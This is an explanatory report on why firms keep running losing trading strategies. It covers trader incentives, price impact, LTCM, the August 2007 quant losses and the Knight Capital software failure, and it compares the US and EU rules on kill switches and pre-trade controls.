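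Banks largely left the analysis of those CDOs to credit rating agencies, which used simpler versions of the formula. Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same kind, as it did for companies in the same industry. Two interviewees had used optimisation software to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large tranches with the top rating. They were exploiting the agencies' models and did not need to believe them. But a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs said the firm had no correlation model of its own, so some people involved may have had little idea of the danger.

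### What bankers did with their own money

In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) found no evidence that the chief executives of 95 US banks sold their shares ahead of the crisis. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in the bank worth more than eight times that year's pay, and the losses on the chief executives' shares were very large. If they had known a crash was coming and carried on for the sake of their bonuses, they should have protected their own wealth.

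Banks whose chief executives had more money tied to the share price did worse, if anything. A one-standard-deviation increase in the chief executive's dollar exposure to the share price was associated with a share return 9.6 percentage points lower in 2007–2008. Banks that paid chief executives a larger share of their compensation in cash bonuses did no worse than the others. These results are evidence against the idea that chief executives knowingly sacrificed shareholders' interests for a quick bonus.

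Fahlenbrach and Stulz's results leave open whether the shareholders' own incentives were the problem. In a heavily indebted bank, shareholders keep the gains from a gamble, while creditors or taxpayers bear part of a very large loss, much as the firm bears a trader's losses. A chief executive with many shares has the same reason to gamble, although one who expected the gamble to fail would have done better to sell the shares first. Fahlenbrach and Stulz also examined the four other best-paid executives at each bank, but not the traders who ran the models.

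Executives can also profit from years of risk-taking even if their bank later fails and they lose a fortune on their remaining shares. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated in 2010 that the top five executives at Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had taken out a total of about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales since 2000. In *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, Bhagat and Bolton (2011) use the term "managerial incentives hypothesis" for the idea that such pay led to excessive risk-taking. The payouts don't show that the executives expected their banks to fail.

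*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) studied people who worked closer to the products. It compared 400 middle managers in mortgage securitisation, the business of turning home loans into securities, with 400 analysts who covered shares outside housebuilding and 400 lawyers who did not practise property law. The managers came mostly from the attendance list of a 2006 industry conference. Public records showed which homes each person had bought and sold. Bonuses did not depend on what people paid for their own homes, so these purchases should reveal what they believed about house prices.

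The securitisation managers were generally no more likely than the analysts or lawyers to sell homes in 2004–2006, when prices were rising fastest. In 2005 they bought about 12 second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7 for the analysts and 8 for the lawyers. Measured against what each group would have earned by keeping its original homes, the managers' trades from 2000 to 2010 left them 2.7 percentage points worse off than the analysts. Managers who worked for sellers of mortgage securities did worse than those who worked for investors, although one might expect the sellers to have known most about the bad loans.

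Larger bonuses could explain some of the purchases. The managers' average recorded income rose 37% between 2000–2003 and 2004–2006, compared with 16% for the analysts. But people who expected a crash should have bought more cautiously relative to their incomes, and Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers did.

The managers were not subprime borrowers, and some may have thought their own neighbourhoods safe while knowing that the loans they sold were bad. Cheng and colleagues also could not tell whether the managers had bet against housing in other ways. Still, the study is good evidence that most of the managers did not expect a general fall in house prices. This is compatible with the copula interviews, because someone can distrust a formula for combining loans and still believe that the loans are sound.

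### Telling incentives from belief in one firm

From the firm's point of view, the trader who is down $50 million should continue only if the chance of recovery is above 59%. The firm could therefore ask its traders for confidential forecasts of that chance and reward them for accuracy. A trader who continues despite putting the chance at 30% is probably responding to pay, while one who puts it at 70% may be mistaken but is doing what the firm would want given that belief.

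Replacing the trader or changing the contract would also help to distinguish the effect of incentives from escalation of commitment. If escalation is the cause, a newcomer with no attachment to the model should be more willing to close the positions. If pay is the cause, a newcomer on the same contract should keep running the model, while the original trader should stop once the bonus no longer depends on a recovery. If complacency is the cause, the firm's monitoring records should show that staff checked the model less over time.

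These tests work less well if pay affects what people believe. In an experiment with loan officers from Indian banks, published in 2015, Shawn Cole, Martin Kanz and Leora Klapper found that the officers' pay contracts distorted their assessments of how risky loans were. A trader's bonus might likewise influence a forecast of 70% that the trader sincerely believes. The firm would then have to change the contract as well as correct the forecast.

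### Deferred pay and clawback

Since the crisis, EU and UK regulators have required banks to defer part of many bonuses for years. If losses or misconduct come to light, banks can cancel the unpaid part (malus) or demand back what they have already paid (clawback). UK rules allow clawback for at least seven years after the award. A trader who books ten years of profit on the first day can therefore still lose part of the bonus if the deal goes wrong in its third year.

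Whether a penalty deters a trader who is already losing depends on what triggers it. Suppose the trader with the $50 million loss has $1 million of earlier bonuses still unpaid. If the firm cancels them only after a loss of more than $100 million, continuing brings an average gain of $0.6 million and an average penalty of $0.7 million, so the trader does better to stop. But if the firm cancels them after any losing year, a trader who stops loses the $1 million, while continuing gives a 30% chance of keeping it. This raises the average benefit of continuing from $0.6 million to $0.9 million. A penalty that grows with the loss avoids adding this incentive to continue.

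Evidence that the rules have changed behaviour is limited. Anya Kleymenova and İrem Tuna reported in 2021 that UK banks took less risk after the UK introduced its pay code, but more of their chief executives left. Capital rules and supervision changed in the same years, so the effect of pay is hard to isolate. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, deferring bonuses weakened their incentive to screen loans carefully. Florian Hoffmann, Roman Inderst and Marcus Opp showed in a 2022 theoretical paper that moderate deferral can improve risk management but very strict rules backfire, because banks adjust the rest of the contract. None of these studies tested whether pay rules lead traders to switch off bad models sooner.

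JPMorgan took back about two years' pay from managers involved in the London Whale losses, but its power to do so had not prevented the losses. The clawback rules that US stock exchanges adopted in 2023 apply only to executives of listed companies that have to correct their accounts, so they would not cover a trader who ran a losing model and reported the losses honestly. In October 2025 UK regulators shortened the deferral period for senior bank managers' bonuses to four years. If a ten-year deal fails in its sixth year, the bank may already have paid the whole bonus and would have to recover it from someone who has left.

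## Positions too large to close

Even a manager who has no bonus at stake and wants to stop a losing model may find it too expensive to close its positions. A kill switch stops the model from trading, but the firm still holds everything the model has bought, and nobody is adjusting the hedges. To end its exposure, the firm has to sell, which pushes the price down.

### The square-root rule

Price impact is the amount by which a firm's trading moves the price against it. *Agent-based models for latent liquidity and concave price impact* (2013) describes it as the largest trading cost for firms that manage substantial assets. Firms split a large order into many small ones, and the average price move between the first trade and the last is roughly:

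impact ≈ σ × √(Q / V)

Here σ is the daily volatility of the price, Q is the size of the whole order and V is the market's daily volume.

Suppose a fund with $50 million of capital owns $500 million of a share, so its leverage is 10. The share has a daily volatility of 2%, and $500 million of it changes hands on a normal day. Selling the whole position pushes the price down by about 2%, which costs the fund $10 million, a fifth of its capital. If only $125 million traded each day, the position would equal four days' volume, the price would fall by 4%, and the sale would cost two fifths of capital. These figures assume that the fund sells every share at the final, lowest price. The early sales fetch more, so the average discount is about two thirds as large, and the cost is 13% of capital in the first case and 27% in the second.

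According to the rule, selling slowly doesn't help much. Over five days the market's volume is five times as large, but its volatility is √5 times as large, and the two effects cancel. The fund is also exposed to ordinary price movements on whatever it hasn't yet sold. If it sells evenly over the five days, those movements alone give its proceeds a standard deviation of about 2.6% of the position, which is more than the expected impact. A firm therefore can't easily measure its impact from a few past sales.

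Researchers have found the rule in many markets, and *The "double" square-root law* (2025) ranks it among the most robust regularities of the last 30 years. They do not agree on why it holds, as *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) acknowledges. Most of the evidence comes from orders much smaller than a day's volume. In the data behind *Co-impact* (2018), the rule fits well for orders between about 0.1% and 10% of volume, and *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) limits it to normal trading conditions. The rule therefore has to be extrapolated for a fund that must sell several days' volume in a crisis. The true cost is probably higher than it predicts, because buyers tend to withdraw when prices are falling fast.

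The rule also applies to the combined orders of all sellers. Suppose ten funds each sell a tenth of a day's volume at the same time. Each would expect to move the price by 0.6% alone, but together they move it by 2%. Traders call it a crowded trade when many firms hold similar positions and might sell them together. A firm in such a trade can badly underestimate the cost of selling even if it knows its own position exactly.

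### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

Portfolio insurance, a method popular with US pension funds in the 1980s, was a simple rule that became dangerous because so many funds used it. To limit losses, funds sold shares, or contracts on a share index, as the market fell. In one simple version, a fund worth $100 million that wants to keep at least $90 million holds shares worth five times the difference, or $50 million. If shares fall by 4%, the fund loses $2 million, the difference shrinks to $8 million and the rule allows only $40 million of shares. The fund still holds $48 million of shares, so it sells $8 million.

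One fund can do this without anyone noticing. If a thousand funds do it, they sell $8 billion into a market that is already falling, which lowers prices further and triggers more sales. A presidential commission estimated that portfolio insurance covered $60 billion to $90 billion of shares before 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%. Prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used the method, so portfolio insurance was at most part of the cause. Every user could have explained every trade, but they lacked a reliable estimate of how much the others would sell.

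Eleven years later Jacobs (1998), in *Long-Term Capital's short-term memory*, saw similarities between portfolio insurance and the near-collapse of Long-Term Capital Management.

### Long-Term Capital Management

John Meriwether and former colleagues from the investment bank Salomon Brothers started the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1994. Two of its partners, Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for work on option pricing. *Arbitrage*, a chapter of the sociologist MacKenzie's 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, reconstructs the fund's trading from interviews with its partners and rivals.

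LTCM mostly looked for two similar assets with different prices. It bought the cheaper one, borrowed and sold the more expensive one, and waited for the prices to converge. Royal Dutch and Shell, for example, shared the income of a single oil group in a fixed ratio of 60 to 40, yet in 1997 Royal Dutch shares cost about 8% more than this ratio implied. LTCM bought Shell and bet against Royal Dutch. A change in the oil price would affect both shares about equally, so it would have little effect on LTCM's profit.

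Many of these price differences were tiny, so the fund borrowed heavily to make trading on them worthwhile. In one $5 billion trade it committed $100 million to $125 million of its own capital and earned $35 million within eight months. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the US regulators on the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, reports that investors earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996, and slightly less than 20% in 1997. At the end of 1997 LTCM returned $2.7 billion to them, which reduced its capital to $4.8 billion. It apparently kept its positions the same size, so its leverage rose by more than half.

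On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its domestic debt and devalued the rouble. Investors around the world rushed into the safest and most easily sold assets, which LTCM had typically bet against. The fund lost $550 million on 21 August and $1.8 billion over the month, which left it with $2.3 billion of capital. At the end of August it held more than $125 billion of assets, over 50 times that capital. The Working Group's often-quoted leverage figure of 25 is based on the capital LTCM had in January.

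LTCM tried to reduce its positions in September, but they were too large. Some of its futures positions exceeded a tenth of all outstanding contracts. On 2 September Meriwether sent investors an estimate of the August losses and invited them to put in more money, and within minutes the letter was on the internet. Anyone who could guess what LTCM owned now had a reason to sell it before LTCM did. Insurers use hurricane bonds to pass on the risk of storm damage. The price of these bonds fell by 20% that day because LTCM was known to hold some, although nobody thought hurricanes had become more likely.

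LTCM and the banks on the other side of its trades passed collateral back and forth as market prices changed. Because there was so little trading, the banks could choose from a wide range of plausible prices, and they chose ones that required LTCM to hand over more collateral. These prices cost LTCM around $1 billion on share index options alone, nearly half of its September losses. Traders in the London Whale case used the same freedom to choose prices to make their own results look better.

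After talks hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, fourteen banks and securities firms agreed on 23 September to invest $3.6 billion in exchange for 90% of the fund. The old owners kept the other 10%, worth about $400 million. LTCM had estimated that its 17 largest trading partners would lose $3 billion to $5 billion if it defaulted. For the new owners, too, keeping the positions was cheaper than selling them immediately, and they finished winding them down in December 1999.

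LTCM's partners could explain their trades and saw the losses every day, but they could no longer close their positions at a cost the fund could bear.

### Faulty models, leverage or imitators

LTCM's risk model was clearly wrong about 1998. It predicted volatility of 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month, so the 44% loss in August was more than ten standard deviations. The partners had tried to be cautious by assuming correlations of about 0.3 between their trades, which had shown correlations of 0.1 or less over five years. During the crisis the correlations rose to around 0.7.

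For n positions of equal size and volatility s, each pair of which has correlation ρ, the volatility of the whole portfolio is:

s × √(1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ)

LTCM had 13 major positions. If they had been equal, the portfolio's volatility would have been 41% of a single position's at a correlation of 0.1, 59% at the cautious assumption of 0.3, and 85% at 0.7. The rise from 0.3 to 0.7 made the portfolio about 1.4 times as volatile. That is far too little to explain the August loss, so the individual positions must also have moved much more than LTCM had allowed for.

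MacKenzie rejects the popular view that LTCM trusted its models blindly. The traders had built many of them and knew their weaknesses, and nobody needed advanced mathematics to see that Royal Dutch and Shell were priced inconsistently. This is a fair defence of the traders' attitude, but they still misestimated the risk. The Working Group criticises the models more specifically for underestimating the effect of LTCM's own positions on the market.

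The second explanation is leverage. MacKenzie considers it almost true by definition, since a fund without debt would have survived, and compares it to blaming a plane crash on the plane having left the ground. He adds that LTCM's leverage in early 1998, about 27, matched the average of the five largest US investment banks at the end of that year. But, as the Working Group observes, investment banks often have other income and sources of cash. If LTCM had kept the $2.7 billion of capital it returned and suffered the same losses, it would have had about $3.1 billion left in late September instead of $400 million, and its trading partners would have had less reason to fear a default.

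Banks and brokers could have limited the borrowing of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) much earlier. *Long-Term Capital Management*, a 1999 report by the US General Accounting Office, blames their weak credit controls for letting the fund grow so large. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets found that they had accepted very little information from LTCM, partly because of its partners' reputation and its impressive track record.

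MacKenzie's own explanation is that too many others held the same trades. LTCM's profits had attracted imitators at banks and hedge funds, and some traders had found the same opportunities independently. On 7 July 1998 Salomon Brothers announced that it would close its US arbitrage desk. The department assigned to sell the desk's positions was not accountable for the resulting losses, so it sold quickly. After the Russian default, a large British bank sold because its managers disliked the daily swings. Some trading desks had to sell because they had reached their value-at-risk limits. The limits worked as intended at each firm, but the forced sales added to the losses at all of them.

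Checking a trade against rivals' opinions may not have helped. In *Reflexivity and Systemic Risk in Quantitative Finance*, Beunza and Stark describe arbitrage traders who compare their models' results with other traders' positions. If most of them have overlooked the same danger, each takes the others' positions as confirmation.

To test his explanation, MacKenzie looked for prices that should have behaved differently if holders of LTCM's trades were selling. One was the swap spread, the difference between the fixed interest rate on a swap (a contract to exchange fixed for floating interest) and the yield on a similar government bond. A general flight to safety should widen swap spreads everywhere, while selling by LTCM's imitators should widen them most where LTCM had bet they would narrow.

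| Country | LTCM's bet on the spread | Increase from June–July to September 1998, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Narrowing | 0.40 |
| United States | Narrowing | 0.23 |
| Japan | Neutral | 0.07 |
| France | Widening | 0.06 |

MacKenzie had data on nine of LTCM's 13 major positions, and all nine were consistent with imitation as the explanation. Five contradicted a simple flight to safety, and the other four possibly did. But the prices came from JWM Partners, the fund that succeeded LTCM, whose partners would benefit if other people's selling were to blame. Nine positions in a single crisis are also a small sample.

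He adds a comparison with September 2001, when the attacks on New York and Washington caused another flight to safety. JWM Partners held broadly similar trades and ended the month roughly even. Perhaps a tenth as much money was in such trades by then, but JWM also used less leverage than LTCM had, so the comparison can't separate the effects of crowding and leverage.

Many apparently unrelated trades lost money at once, and the best explanation is that other firms had copied them. Leverage best explains why LTCM couldn't wait for the trades to recover. The Royal Dutch premium, which passed 17% during the crisis, had disappeared by the spring of 2001, as LTCM had bet it would, but LTCM had run out of money more than two years earlier.

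### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, hedge funds that chose shares by computer model suffered losses with almost no warning from their models. These funds bought some shares and bet against others in equal amounts, so movements in the whole market should have had little effect on them. According to press reports, some of the most consistently profitable funds had lost 5% to 30% so far that month. Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, even one such day would not be expected in the lifetime of the universe, which suggests that the risk estimates were wrong.

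Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy that each day bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better. Before trading costs, it earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995 but only 0.13% in 2007, as more money went into such strategies. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed leverage of almost 9 in 2007 to match the return that leverage of 2 had produced in 1998. Their measure of leverage adds together bets on rising and falling prices.

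With leverage of 8, the simulated strategy lost 4.6% on Tuesday 7 August, 11.3% on Wednesday and 11.4% on Thursday. It gained 23.7% on Friday.

Khandani and Lo argue that somebody had to sell a large portfolio of this kind in a hurry. They suspect the seller was a fund or bank trading desk that ran several strategies, had lost money on mortgage-related credit, and raised cash by selling shares because they were easier to sell. Its sales, and its purchases of the shares it had bet against, caused losses for every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reduced their own positions, which deepened the losses on Thursday. Many firms had similar positions because they searched the same price history for patterns and used the same commercial risk software.

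Several facts support this account. The main share indices rose slightly on Tuesday and Wednesday, so bad news about the economy can't explain the losses on those days. The simulated losses were largest in mid-sized companies, which such funds would favour because large companies offered little profit and small ones were hard to trade. The losses also reversed sharply on Friday, which would not have happened if the value of the shares had changed for good.

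But the evidence is indirect, and Khandani and Lo called their conclusions tentative. They revised the timing in a later paper with the same main title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011). Their simulations pointed to funds reducing positions throughout July, a short burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of Monday 6 August. They also concluded that traders who normally stand ready to buy and sell withdrew from 8 August onwards, which would have made every sale more expensive.

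### Hold or cut?

The table applies the simulated returns to a fund that starts Tuesday with $100 million of capital and leverage of 8. It leaves out the cost of selling.

| What the fund did | Capital on Thursday evening | Capital on Friday evening |
|---|---|---|
| Kept its bets the same size | $72.6 million | $96.3 million |
| Halved them on Wednesday evening | $78.3 million | $90.2 million |
| Closed them on Wednesday evening | $84.0 million | $84.0 million |
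| Closed them on Thursday evening | $72.6 million | $72.6 million |

The fund that kept its positions recovered most of its losses, while the one that closed them on Thursday evening locked in its loss just before the recovery. A firm would have done best by trusting its model, even though it could not use the model to explain what was happening.

The managers who reduced their positions did not know on Thursday that the selling was over. By then the fund that held on had leverage of 11. Two more days like Thursday would have reduced its capital to about $50 million and raised its leverage to 16, and its lenders would probably have sold its positions at even worse prices. Khandani and Lo call the decision to cut risk "both prudent and, unfortunately, disastrous". Some managers had no choice, because their lenders had limited how much they could borrow.

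There is little detailed evidence of managers overriding their models that week. Khandani and Lo infer the reductions from the pattern of returns and do not compare individual firms' decisions. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of Renaissance Technologies, Jim Simons ordered staff to reduce the main fund's positions, although Peter Brown, a senior executive, wanted to keep following the model. The strategy soon recovered, so the model would have done better without Simons's intervention. But he was trying to protect the firm from failure, and one lucky week does not show that the protection wasn't worth the forgone returns.

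The fund's leverage mattered more than its decision on Thursday. With leverage of 4, it would have lost less than 14% by Thursday evening and could probably have waited without asking its lenders. Selling also cost each fund more because others were selling at the same time. A manager who planned to exit at a 15% loss, like the one with a stop-loss rule, was therefore relying on prices that would not be available when everyone else had the same plan.

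### Losses in 2025 and 2026

Goldman Sachs estimated that funds that trade shares by model lost roughly 4% in June and July 2025. The losses built up in small daily amounts while shares that many funds had bet against rose. Crowding may have contributed, but unlike in 2007, there was no sudden collapse and rebound.

In 2026 the losses became more sudden and spread to more kinds of fund. Goldman Sachs tracks three groups: funds that pick shares by hand, systematic funds that use models, and multi-strategy funds. Each group lost more than 0.8% on 4 February, again on 28 July and again on 15 October, according to Portfolio's *Évek óta nem látott roppanás a tőzsdéken, világszerte megütötték a kedvelt alapokat* (2026), which drew on Reuters. All three had not lost that much on the same day between the start of the Covid pandemic and the end of 2025.

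Losses were even larger on 22 October. Zhen and Sen, in *Hedge fund returns worsen this week as tech selloff deepens*, reported that all three groups lost more than 1% and that losses in crowded AI-related trades forced funds to reduce their positions. Systematic funds lost 1.3% in their third-worst day since December 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Hedge funds log widest daily drawdown since Covid in stock rout*. Dagens PS's *Hedgefonderna blöder efter börsraset* (2026) reported that hedge funds closed positions over the month at the fastest pace in more than a decade, and that Goldman Sachs thought this had added to the turmoil.

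This evidence for crowding is weaker than the evidence from 2007. Many funds lost money on 22 October simply because they owned technology shares, as the Nasdaq Composite index fell by 2.6% that day. Goldman Sachs also noted that prices rose in shares that many funds had bet against. Funds buying these shares back to close their bets would raise prices, but so could other buyers. A 1.3% loss is small compared with the double-digit losses in Khandani and Lo's simulation, and there are no reports that a systematic fund could not leave its positions.

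Some managers nevertheless changed their firms in response. cash's *Marktchaos* (2026) describes a client letter from Greg Eisner, who runs the quantitative hedge fund Engineers Gate. He complained that funds with many separate teams keep exiting the same positions at the same time, and said he wanted his own firm to be positioned differently when they do. He had just parted with most of a team that managed a considerable share of the firm's money, because its results over 18 months were not good enough.

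*The market's big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players*, by Morrow and Towfighi, reported that the US hedge fund Situational Awareness had borrowed heavily to buy AI-related shares. In July 2026 its lenders demanded collateral, and it had to sell its listed holdings to its rival Citadel. The case shows only the danger of leverage, because the fund's trades followed its founder's belief that demand for AI would keep growing, and there is no evidence that it lost control of a trading model.

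### Choosing a size the firm can sell

A firm can use the square-root rule to limit the size of a position before building it. Suppose a fund with leverage of 10 is willing to lose 10% of its capital when exiting a position. It can then accept a 1% fall in price, and at a daily volatility of 2% the rule allows a position of 25% of a day's volume. If nine other funds of the same size would sell at the same time, the limit for each fund drops to 2.5% of a day's volume.

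The fund knows its own position but has to guess how many other funds hold the same one. Shrinking returns are one clue, especially if rivals seem to be borrowing more to make up for them. Banks that lend to many hedge funds can see more of the overlap, and some publish summaries of it. None of this gives an exact figure, so a careful fund would assume that more funds share its position than it can detect. It also has to sell while the trade is still profitable, when selling costs least but its managers least want to do it.

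## Switching off a system that is running

Keeping positions small enough to sell doesn't help if a faulty program keeps adding to them. On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, a US broker and trading firm, turned 212 customer orders into about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions in 45 minutes. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but the software kept trading while engineers looked for the fault.

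### What stopping requires

Suppose an execution model has an order to buy 10,000 shares, and a bug makes it keep buying after the order is filled. Someone has to notice that the purchases are wrong and work out which program is making them. Someone with the authority to halt the program then has to decide to do so, and needs a working way to do it, such as a command that disconnects the program from the exchange. By then the firm may own 300,000 unwanted shares, which it has to sell or hedge.

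To stop a live system, a firm must detect the fault, find its source, have the authority and the means to halt the system, and deal with the positions left behind. It can skip finding the source if it is willing to stop more than the faulty program. For example, if it can't tell which of its 40 programs is buying the shares, it can disconnect all 40, though this also interrupts the 39 that work.

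### How Knight's old code came back

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS system was an order router that took a customer's order, called the parent, and sent smaller child orders to exchanges until the parent was filled. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the losses to Power Peg, a function of this router that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

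Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything activated Power Peg after that, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, starting on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new router code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" would activate the new function on a server with the new code, but would activate Power Peg on a server with only the old code.

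Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second technician to check the installation, and nobody noticed the missed server.

### The morning of 1 August

The first warnings were 97 automated e-mails that an internal system sent to a group of Knight's staff, starting at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. The e-mails mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

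When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, while the eighth sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the parent orders were filled, but the router did not receive that information. Over the next 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades, an average of nearly 1,500 a second.

Several controls might have limited the damage. Knight kept its order prices within 9.5% of the market price, but this limit did not cover orders that, like these 212, had arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. The unwanted shares went into the 33 Account, which had a $2 million limit. At the average rate the positions grew, the account would have passed that limit within a second, but Knight had not linked it to any automatic control that would have blocked further orders.

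Senior staff could see positions building up in the 33 Account on PMON, Knight's main risk monitoring screen. PMON did not display the limits, so staff had to remember them, and it generated no automatic alerts. It also lagged when trading was heavy, so its figures were inaccurate that morning. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

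The engineers tried to repair the router while it was connected to the market. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, apparently because they suspected it was the problem. New orders carrying the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of 80 stocks and sold short a net $3.15 billion of 74 others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%, so Knight built many of its positions at prices that its own orders distorted. It lost more than $460 million, up from the $440 million it first announced. Within a week, a group of investors put in $400 million to rescue the firm, and in July 2013 it merged with a rival, GETCO.

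### Which requirement failed

Knight partly met the first requirement. It missed the e-mails, but senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening. They may not have grasped how large the problem was, because the screen was slow and showed no limits. Still, deciding sooner to disconnect would probably have saved more money than a faster alarm.

Knight's most visible failure was not finding the source of the fault. Its engineers misdiagnosed the fault and spread it as a result, and they did not use the e-mails that named Power Peg in their search. But Knight could have halted SMARS without knowing why it was misbehaving. SMARS accounted for roughly 1% of trading in US-listed shares, compared with 10% for Knight as a whole, so disconnecting it would have interrupted only part of the business.

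The lack of clear authority was therefore more damaging. Knight had no procedures for a serious incident and relied mainly on its technology staff. The SEC concluded that these staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Its order does not establish whether an engineer could have disconnected SMARS without permission. An engineer who is unsure whether they can disconnect a system will tend to keep looking for a fix, which is clearly part of the job.

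Knight must have had some way to stop its router, SMARS, since the orders eventually stopped. But it had no prepared procedure for halting SMARS when the router behaved abnormally. The firm was familiar with automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down when they exceeded a profit-and-loss limit. The positions left behind then caused what the SEC calls significant problems with the capital Knight had to hold as a broker.

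Knight's router, SMARS, kept trading because stopping it required a decision that nobody had clear instructions to make. The staff were trying to end the problem, but they treated repairing the router and stopping it as the same task. The SEC's order describes no decision to keep trading, and nobody at Knight stood to earn a bonus from the faulty orders or had a past decision to defend by letting them continue.

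Some of Knight's earlier choices made the losses possible. It left Power Peg on the servers in 2003 and did not retest it in 2005. It also had a warning in October 2011, after a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems. One desk mistakenly kept using the test data when trading began on Monday, quoted wrong prices, and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight then restricted that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added a check of the test data to a checklist.

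These repairs were sensible, and the rule that stopped the system after a trade was the kind of automatic halt that SMARS lacked. But Knight applied them only to the system that had failed and did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders for other reasons. A broader review might have missed Power Peg, which nobody was thinking about, but it could have shown that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. That check would have caught the fault even if nobody knew Power Peg existed.

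### What the US market access rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. The market access rule, *§ 240.15c3–5* of the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or that let customers do so. They must have controls that reject orders that would take the firm or a customer over a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that are too large, badly priced or apparently duplicated. They must also keep their financial controls under their own direct and exclusive control, review the whole system at least once a year, and have their chief executives certify compliance.

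A broker that follows the rule automatically stops orders when they reach a limit. The rule does not mention a kill switch or require a firm to be able to close its positions. It does not bind a hedge fund that trades through a broker, although the broker's limits apply to the fund's orders. In the Knight case, the SEC concluded that the rule's general duty to manage the risks of market access created a need for guidance on disconnecting.

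The rule was already in force when Knight's router, SMARS, failed. Knight's compliance department had listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, although the rule required him to certify that its controls did comply. The wording was accidental, and he believed the firm was compliant. Correct wording would not have exposed the danger, because the reviews had never considered it. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

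### What the EU and UK kill switch does

The European Commission's regulation on algorithmic trading, known as RTS 6, has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept its own version after leaving the EU. Article 12 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel some orders and leave the rest.

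ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm with several trading systems can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single switch, as long as one decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any chosen part of them.

Taken literally, Article 12 would have done little to help Knight. If the firm had cancelled every open order at 9:35, its router would have sent new child orders within a second. A useful kill switch also has to block new orders. The regulation deals with this separately in its article on business continuity, which requires a firm to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm, a policy on when to use the kill function, and other ways of managing its orders and positions while the system is off. The firm must test these arrangements every year.

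Other articles would have been more useful to Knight. A firm must monitor its algorithms in real time and generate alerts within five seconds. It must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat before the system disables it, after which only a designated member of staff can switch it back on. The annual tests include running the systems at twice the highest volume of the past six months, which might have revealed how PMON slowed in heavy trading.

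| To stop a live system, a firm needs | US market access rule | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds |
| The source | Not mentioned | Every order traceable to an algorithm and a trader, desk or client |
| Authority | Not mentioned | A policy on using the kill function; staff with authority who can reach one another in an emergency |
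| Means | Automatic rejection of orders over preset limits | Automatic rejection, cancellation of all open orders, and shutdown arrangements |
| A way to handle the positions | Not mentioned | A plan for managing them |

RTS 6 requires a firm to have a plan for its positions, but neither rule requires the firm to be able to sell them at a cost it can afford.

Exchanges provide a second way to stop a firm's orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders, for instance at the request of a member that is technically unable to cancel them itself. Under CME Group's *MTF Venue Kill Functionality Policy* (2019), which covers its BrokerTec platform, the customer, the clearing house or a regulator can request cancellation, and the venue can also act on its own initiative. This helps a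 firm whose own systems have frozen, but a venue can cancel only the orders placed with it, so a firm that trades on 20 venues would have to contact all of them.

### The FCA's review and ESMA's briefing

The FCA's 2025 review of ten trading firms suggests that controls at the point where orders leave a firm have become common. The review found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten, and it reports that many firms ran them on an internal server so that orders breaching the controls could not leave the firm. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that they examined closely.

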